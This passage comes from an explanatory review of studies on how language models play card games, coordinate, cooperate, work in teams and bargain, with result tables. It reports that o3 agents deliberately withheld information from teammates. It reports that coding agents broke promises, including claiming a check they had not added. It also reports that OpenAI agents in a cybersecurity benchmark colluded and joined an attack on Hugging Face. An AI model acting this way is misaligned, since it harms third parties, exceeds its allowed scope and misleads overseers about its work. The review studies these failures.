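Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has used a related method on ordinary benchmarks. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham found that the main pattern in models' scores was general capability. The next pattern separated models that were good at working as agents but comparatively weak at vision and mathematics, as Claude models were at the time. Models that are strong at practical tasks can therefore be somewhat weaker at mathematics, even when companies train them for both. Few ordinary benchmarks involve other agents,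 so the analysis can't show whether game skill forms a separate pattern.

### Playing against a perfect opponent

A language model could beat other language models and still play badly. Shadarevian and colleagues therefore calculated an equilibrium for 27 of their 50 games and had ten models play against it. Five frontier models (the most capable available) nearly broke even, losing an average of 0.004 chips per deal, while the three weakest lost 0.88.

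The researchers also calculated how many chips the models gave up in each decision, compared with the best action, in 24 of these games. GPT-6 Astra gave up nothing in 99.1 per cent of its decisions. The frontier models as a group gave up nothing in 98 per cent of their decisions in the easiest third of the games and 93 per cent in the hardest third. For the weakest models, the figures were 89 and 69 per cent.

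A model that breaks even against an equilibrium policy makes few mistakes, but it may still be easy to beat. In matching pennies, a player who always shows heads breaks even against an opponent who plays heads and tails equally often, but loses to one who notices the pattern. Language models have the same weakness to some degree. When models were asked the same question ten times in situations where the equilibrium policy requires randomising, GPT-6 Astra varied its answer in only 9 per cent of those situations.

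GPT-6 Astra's failure to randomise matters little in these games. The researchers estimate that a perfect opponent could use it to win about 0.02 chips per deal if all of Astra's other moves were perfect. But they could not solve 23 of the games, including most of the hardest, so nobody knows how a model would do in those games against an opponent trained to beat it. The Go program KataGo also looked almost perfect until researchers trained an opponent to beat it.

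### Why modelling the opponent did not pay

Planning explains much of the frontier models' lead, while opponent modelling seems to explain very little. The gap between the six best models and the three worst shrank as opponent dependence rose.

The models' written reasoning supports the same conclusion. Shadarevian and colleagues had another language model grade the reasoning behind 9,778 moves, from 0 to 3, for how much it considered the player's own cards, future moves and the opponent. In games where private information matters most, each extra point for reasoning about one's own cards was associated with 1.15 more chips than it was in other games. In games with high temporal contingency, each extra point for planning ahead was associated with 0.93 more chips than it was in other games. Reasoning about the opponent had no clear benefit, even in the games where the opponent mattered most.

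Accurate knowledge of the opponent did help. In a separate experiment, models played against fixed programs, sometimes with a description of the program's policy. The description improved their results by an average of 0.72 chips per game. For five of these games, the researchers could calculate the best and worst possible responses, so they scored each model from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). GPT-5.4 scored about 1 with the description and 0.81 without it. In these games, it could do the planning part of multi-agent competence, finding an almost perfect response to a forecast it was given, but it did less well when it had to guess how the opponent would play.

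In one small game with three cards, both players know who holds the queen, so the other player must have the jack or the king. GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra both worked out the equilibrium, in which a player with the jack bluffs nine times in thirteen and the player with the queen does equally well by calling or folding. GPT-5.4 folded the queen, which happened to be right because the models in the tournament hardly ever bluffed. But GPT-6 Astra bluffed with the jack against Llama, which called every time, and lost six chips per bluff. The best card player overall had a rating of −0.95 in this game.

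A human expert in Astra's seat might have made the same bluff. Astra had no way to know that it was playing Llama, and a single deal gives almost no chance to find out. The games also offered little reward for adapting to an opponent. In simulations with simple players, the best action against a known opponent did almost no better than the best action against a typical one in any of the 50 games.

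Opponent modelling therefore failed to help partly because of the study's design, as Shadarevian and colleagues acknowledge. The study shows that generally capable models can plan well in unfamiliar games with hidden cards. It hardly tests whether they can learn a particular opponent's habits over many rounds, the ability that an AI strong at science but weak in games would be most likely to lack.

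### Following the rules, public tournaments and prediction problems

A model that loses track of the rules will lose the game no matter what it believes about its opponent. In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) tested whether four models could follow the rules of 35 games written in a formal logical language. The models had to work out the next position, list the legal moves and follow the game over several turns, but did not have to play well. Gemini 2.5 Pro got the next position exactly right 96 per cent of the time, but this fell to 73 per cent after five moves. When the researchers replaced names such as "capture" with meaningless terms, it fell to 58 per cent.

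The four models ranked in the same order on all four tasks when scored with partial credit, with Gemini 2.5 Pro first and Llama 3.3 70B last. Llama's poor results at cards may therefore have more to do with following complicated rules than with strategy. In some disputes over whether a model is bad at games, the first thing to check would be whether it can follow the rules. All four models are now well behind the frontier.

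Public tournaments use more familiar games. Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a site that hosts data science competitions, opened Game Arena in 2025. Game Arena bases its rankings on more than a hundred matches between every pair of models, according to Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*. OpenAI's o3 won the opening chess exhibition, Chessdom reported.

By February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in both chess and Werewolf, a conversation game in which villagers try to identify the liars among them. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the models spotted inconsistencies between what players said and how they voted. Two models from one company are not enough to show that skill at chess usually goes with skill at detecting lies. Kelly also works for Google DeepMind, which makes both models.

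A different model won at poker. GPT-5.2 had the highest rating in Vals AI's *Poker Agent*, in which 17 models played 20,000 hands at tables of ten. The tournaments' results are hard to combine because each used its own set of models and rating method. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Lanctot, 2026) proposes a common ranking for ten games, including board games, games with hidden information and social games. It keeps a game from dominating the total just because models play it more often, and describes which skills each game tests. Such rankings could show that a model is excellent at chess but poor at social games, which a single overall score would hide.

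An older study, *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), tested how models reason when something predicts their choices, as in the two-box example. Some of its questions have an answer that all decision theorists accept, while others are disputed. Models that did better on the agreed questions leaned more towards evidential decision theory on the disputed ones.

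Evidential agents cooperate with their own copies in a prisoner's dilemma, and causal agents don't. More capable models might therefore choose differently from weaker ones in that game, even if both understand it equally well. But the models in that study only answered questions, and they are several generations old.

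## Cooperation, negotiation and teamwork among language models

Frontier models did well at unfamiliar zero-sum card games mostly because they planned well. Their results are less likely to match their problem-solving ability in games that also depend on trust, shared conventions and which player yields.

A model may do poorly in such a game because it lacks an ability, because its training gave it a disposition such as a readiness to give in, because the prompt doesn't specify whose payoff it should maximise, or because competent players are stuck in a bad equilibrium. Only a missing ability would show that a model can be good at solving problems and bad at games, so it matters which of the other causes an experiment can rule out.

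### Taking turns

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, had GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 and two older OpenAI models play 1,224 games against each other. In each game, two players chose between two actions for ten rounds, given the payoffs and the history of play. A model's score was its points divided by the most it could have earned if both players had always acted for its benefit. GPT-4 scored 0.99 in games where one outcome is best for both players, 0.87 in games like the prisoner's dilemma, and 0.80 in a group that includes the game about the café and the museum.

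These scores exaggerate the models' trouble with coordination. If a player earns 10 for meeting at its own favourite place and 7 for meeting at the other player's, two players who took turns perfectly would average 8.5 each and score only 0.85.

In a simpler test that gives better evidence, the researchers paired GPT-4 with a program that alternated between the two places, as people often do in this game. GPT-4 chose its favourite place in every round, met its partner five times and earned 50 points. If it had followed the pattern, it would have earned 85 points (5 × 10 + 5 × 7).

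When Akata and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict its partner's next move, it was right from round 5 onwards, or from round 3 when they presented the game as one between two other players. They then prompted it to predict the partner's move and consider the possible outcomes before choosing, a technique they call *social chain-of-thought*. With this prompt, GPT-4 alternated from round 5 and coordinated with its partner in eight rounds out of ten. The prompt also improved coordination when 195 people played against GPT-4.

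The original failure was a real gap in multi-agent competence, because GPT-4 could make the forecast but didn't use it unless told to. A bad equilibrium can't explain the failure, since the partner's behaviour was fixed and a better reply was available. An unstated goal can't explain it either. Insisting on its favourite lowered GPT-4's score by 35 points and its partner's by 50, so the choice was wrong whether GPT-4 was trying to help itself, its partner or both. One extra instruction closed most of the gap, and reasoning models may no longer need it.

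GPT-4's behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma probably wasn't a failure, though it also looks like one. When one partner defected in the first round and then cooperated whatever GPT-4 did, GPT-4 never cooperated with it again. Against such a partner, defecting earns 10 points per round and cooperating earns 8, so GPT-4 scored more by defecting. When the prompt mentioned that other players sometimes make mistakes, GPT-4 became more forgiving.

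### Contributing to a common pool

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang et al., 2025) studied a dilemma with more players. In each of 15 rounds, seven copies of a model each received 20 tokens, chose one of two groups, and decided how many tokens to put into that group's pool. The researchers multiplied each pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group's members, whatever each had put in. In one of the groups, members could spend further tokens to reward or punish each other.

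The table compares some of the models with people in an earlier experiment. The o1 and o3 models are reasoning models, while GPT-4o and Llama are not. The o1-preview figures come from a single run.

| Player | Average contribution (out of 20) | Contributions of 5 or less | Tokens earned per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | – | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
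| o3-mini (medium effort) | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |

The reasoning models contributed less and earned less, but o1-mini was right when it wrote, in the group without punishments, that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. In a pool shared by seven agents, each contributed token becomes 1.6 tokens, but the contributor gets back only 0.23. An agent that put in all 20 of its tokens while the others gave nothing would lose about 15. It couldn't build a reputation for generosity either, because the researchers shuffled the agents' identities every round.

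By design, the prompts didn't tell the agents what to aim for. The low contributions could therefore come from an unstated goal, a selfish disposition or a bad equilibrium. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, so it gives little reason to think that o1-mini was *unable* to cooperate.

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado found a similar pattern in six games of cooperation and punishment. Reasoning models cooperated less and were less willing to punish others for not cooperating. Groups with more reasoning models gained less overall.

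Results from newer models make it doubtful that reasoning is the main cause. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,535 high-stakes scenarios with the structure of simple games. In one, two rival defence ministers must each decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment. Fifteen models each played both sides of every scenario once, with no communication between the sides. The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which some of these models reached the outcome with the highest total payoff. In the last column, the players want to make the same choice and don't mind which one.

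| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Café or museum | Pure coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98 | 70 | 68 | 91 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84 | 84 | 44 | 78 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77 | 79 | 37 | 73 |
| GPT-5.2 | 59 | 31 | 40 | 81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9 | 31 | 57 | 92 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2 | 20 | 50 | 88 |

Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast are 96 points apart in the prisoner's dilemma but only 3 apart in pure coordination. If Grok had trouble following the scenarios, it should have done badly in both. The two models more likely differ in disposition, or in whose interests they assumed they should serve. General ability doesn't explain the difference, since Llama 3.2 3B, a tiny model by current standards, cooperated far more often than Gemini 3 Pro.

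The low scores in the café game don't show a lack of ability either. If two copies of a model each pick their own favourite with probability p, they meet with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. To do better, they need some detail in the story that makes one outcome stand out. Choosing between the two outcomes is a problem of equilibrium selection, and a cleverer model playing a copy of itself might not do any better.

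### When helping costs nothing

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested cooperation among agents with no conflict of interest and a clear goal. Ten copies of a model worked on tasks that each required four pieces of information, most of them held by other agents. Agents could request and send pieces for free, and a sender kept its own copy. The instructions told every agent to cooperate and to maximise the whole system's revenue. A simple program completed about 204 tasks in 20 rounds by requesting every piece it needed, sending whatever anyone requested and submitting each task as soon as it was finished.

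Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79 per cent as many tasks as this program, Claude Sonnet 4 completed 65 per cent and o3-mini 50 per cent. OpenAI's o3, which is more capable than o3-mini, completed only 17 per cent. Across the eight models tested, the rank correlation between these results and LMArena scores was 0.08, though eight models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

To find out why models failed, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. The table shows the results as a percentage of what the simple program achieved.

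| Model | Normal play | Automatic requests | Automatic sending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

When the system answered every request automatically, o3 did almost perfectly, so it could ask for information and finish tasks. When the system made the requests, o3 only had to answer them but still did very badly. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3 was withholding information, and they found that some agents in poorly performing groups wrote that they were doing so deliberately. A small bonus for sending information improved results for models like o3. GPT-4.1-mini did badly even when the system sent it everything it asked for, so it lacked basic competence at the task. Models with this problem did about twice as well when the prompt spelled out the steps.

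This is one of the few experiments that can distinguish a disposition from a lack of ability, but the method isn't perfect. In normal play, o3-mini answered 95 per cent of requests. With automatic requests, its result fell from 50 to 17 per cent, which is odd if it was simply unwilling to share. Perhaps it couldn't handle so many requests at once, which would be a lack of competence. The models are also well over a year old.

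### One agent or two

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared solving with cooperating directly by giving the same 652 programming tasks to one agent and to a team of two. Each task consisted of two new features for the same piece of software. The features usually required changes to the same parts of the code, but they were compatible, since human programmers had written a solution that contained both. The solo agent built both features. In the team version, each agent built one feature in its own copy of the code, and the two could message each other at any time. The researchers then merged the two sets of changes and tested both features.

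Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded at about 25 per cent of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent doing all the work. On 46 of the tasks, the success rate fell from 69 per cent with two agents to 47 per cent with three and 30 per cent with four.

The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, yet they succeeded no more often than agents who couldn't communicate at all. Messages did help them avoid editing the same lines. Conflicting edits occurred in 29 per cent of cases when an agent began by sending a plan, and in 51 per cent when none did. But agreeing on who edits which lines is not enough. In one case, two agents successfully divided up the lines but still failed because they hadn't discussed which values their code should use.

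Khatua and colleagues also read the records of 50 failures to find the causes. In 42 per cent, an agent had been told its partner's plan but worked as if the partner wouldn't carry it out. In 32 per cent, an agent broke a promise, for example by reporting that it had added a check that wasn't in the merged code. In the remaining 26 per cent, an agent failed to communicate, for example by not answering a direct question.

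An agent that ignores a plan it has just heard resembles GPT-4 with its alternating partner, since both have information they don't use. Conflicting interests can't explain much of this, because both agents failed if their changes clashed. The solo results show that the models could do the programming. The remaining explanation is that they lack the ability to coordinate, but the experiment didn't compare them with people. Two human programmers who couldn't see each other's work might also do worse than one who could see everything.

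*The Collaboration Tax* (2026) uses a fairer solo comparison. The single agent gets all the information and can revise its answer once, because two agents in conversation can reconsider theirs several times. Revising improved solo scores by much less than the gap between an agent working alone and one working with a copy of itself, so extra thinking time doesn't explain that gap.

Models that perform better alone also tend to perform better in teams. *MECoBench* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on physical tasks in simulated environments. Their solo results correlated positively with their results on tasks that required two agents, although the InternVL3.5 family did well alone and badly in pairs. Most models also did better with a partner on tasks that didn't require one. *TeamBench* (2026) found that teams rarely beat single agents on average, and that a team's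 gain depended strongly on the model's solo ability.

### Difficult teammates

The models in *CooperBench* were already a few months old when the results came out. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 newer models on 240 tasks drawn from sources such as accident reports, medical cases and negotiations. Each model did every task alone with all the facts, then in a team where everyone behaved well, and then in a team where one member caused a problem. That member followed a script with several branches, so it reacted to the model but always posed the same problem. For each model, the researchers counted only the tasks it could solve alone.

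With well-behaved teammates, the five frontier models passed 96 to 98 per cent of these tasks. Working in a team therefore did little to lower their scores, at least when they didn't have to merge separately written code. When a teammate caused a problem, every model's score fell by 20 to 47 points. The table gives scores out of 100 for five of the models. The overall score is the average across eight kinds of problem, three of which have their own columns.

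| Model | Overall | Sharing information | Taking initiative | Handling conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 76.6 | 94 | 73 | 30 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.5 | 91 | 87 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.0 | 92 | 72 | 8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 55.6 | 24 | 23 | 45 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 30.6 | 18 | 0 | 53 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that teamwork is a distinct ability, because models of nearly equal general capability differ by up to 11 points as teammates. But teamwork and general capability were still strongly linked across the 18 models, with a rank correlation of 0.76 between the number of tasks a model solved alone and its overall teamwork score. Strong models were usually much better at noticing that a teammate needed help or held an important fact.

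Handling conflict is the exception. In these tasks, a teammate demands a particular split of a deal and threatens to leave. A model that gives in scores nothing. One that refuses to give in gets half a point, or a full point if it also brings the team to its best possible deal. The rank correlation between this score and the overall score is about −0.2, so models that were better teammates overall did no better on these tasks. Frontier models reached the best deal only 14 per cent of the time, and their average score implies that they gave in about four times in five. Nemotron's higher score may come more from refusing to give in than from skill, since holding firm earns half marks.

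The frontier models could find the best deal when they worked alone, and the script allowed the teammate to back down, so neither poor planning nor a bad equilibrium explains why the models gave in. They also refused unsafe shortcuts at least 93 per cent of the time, which shows that they could resist pressure. They probably gave in because their training has made them firm about safety and accommodating about almost everything else. The test can't prove this, and the models may instead have believed the threat to leave, which would be a failure of opponent modelling.

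Being too helpful can also do harm outside tests. Wu and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity benchmark found a way to contact each other. They then joined an attack on the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, although they recognised that this was outside their task. METR, which evaluates AI systems, blamed this partly on "a general inclination to help their 'peers'".

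### Bargaining

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared people, language models and a purpose-built program in a trading game. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player has private values for the other colours, between 10 cents and a dollar. If a blue chip is worth 20 cents to one player and 90 cents to another, and the first trades it to the second for a green chip, the first gains 30 cents and the second gains 40. Players take turns proposing trades, and each game has nine proposals.

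The researchers recruited 216 people and paid them according to their gains. They then repeated the same games with groups of GPT-4o, groups of Gemini 1.5 Pro and groups of a Bayesian program, which started with every possible set of values for the other players and ruled out those that didn't fit their decisions. The program always proposed the trade with the highest expected gain for itself.

Groups of the Bayesian program achieved 74 to 80 per cent of the greatest possible total gain, depending on the number of colours. People and GPT-4o did about equally well, achieving between 54 and 69 per cent, and Gemini achieved 42 to 45 per cent. People tended to offer as many chips as they asked for. GPT-4o often offered more than it asked for, sometimes at a loss, and other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted. The Bayesian program asked for more than it offered and had many offers rejected.

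Qian and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether these styles come from limited reasoning, social norms or training. GPT-4o would probably lose more through its generosity against a tougher trader, but each group contained only one kind of player, so the experiment didn't test this. Both models date from 2024. An AI with no intuition for bargaining could perhaps write a program like the Bayesian one, if the game had equally clear rules and a known range of values.

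Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested bargaining with real goods. In December 2025, the company interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, gave each a $100 budget, and let AI agents negotiate for them without further human help. In the market whose deals were actually carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

The company also ran three other versions of the market. In two of them, it randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 to represent each person. People made about two more deals when they had Opus. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the average price was about $20. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

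This is good evidence that a more capable model gets better results in a mixed-motive game, because the people, goods and instructions stayed the same. It is less clear which differences between the models mattered. Haiku may have judged prices badly or just given in more easily. Anthropic found that instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect once it controlled for those sellers' higher asking prices, so a tougher manner alone apparently didn't help. The study compared only two models from one company, so it can't show whether a model could be excellent at mathematics and still bargain as poorly as Haiku.

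### Predicting and persuading people

If models fail with partners because they can't tell what others think, they should also fail tests of theory of mind. Early results depended heavily on wording. *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) showed that small changes to a standard story, such as making a container transparent, could lead a model to the wrong answer. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4 matched or beat people on several tests, including false-belief tests, but had trouble recognising when someone had said something tactless. By 2025, researchers were reporting adult-level results on higher-order questions, such as what Ann thinks Bob believes about Carol.

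Models still struggle with harder versions. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) tested current models on 1,800 higher-order questions in September 2026. When prompted to reason step by step, GPT-6 Sol answered 59.4 per cent correctly, Claude Opus 5.5 59.1 per cent and DeepSeek V4 Pro 45.6 per cent. With a procedure called HopTrace, all three scored between 70 and 73 per cent. DeepSeek's lower initial score therefore seems to have come from how it worked through the questions. The models ran without extended thinking, so these results may understate what they can do.

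A good score on such questions doesn't guarantee good play. GPT-4 could predict the choices of an alternating partner but still failed to match them. Some newer tests therefore require a model to act on what it infers. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026) uses *Schelling points*, which are choices people make because they expect others to make them too. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) examines whether a model can lead someone to a particular belief through its actions as well as its words.

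Language models can already influence people effectively in conversation, and in experiments they have matched or beaten human persuaders, so they are not generally bad at dealing with people.

However, persuasion makes different demands from the games in which models did badly. The listener usually isn't trying to outwit the speaker, and the two don't have to divide anything or coordinate their actions. A persuader can also succeed with arguments that work on most people, without figuring out what this listener thinks. A negotiator facing a threat to walk away, by contrast, has to judge whether the other person means it.
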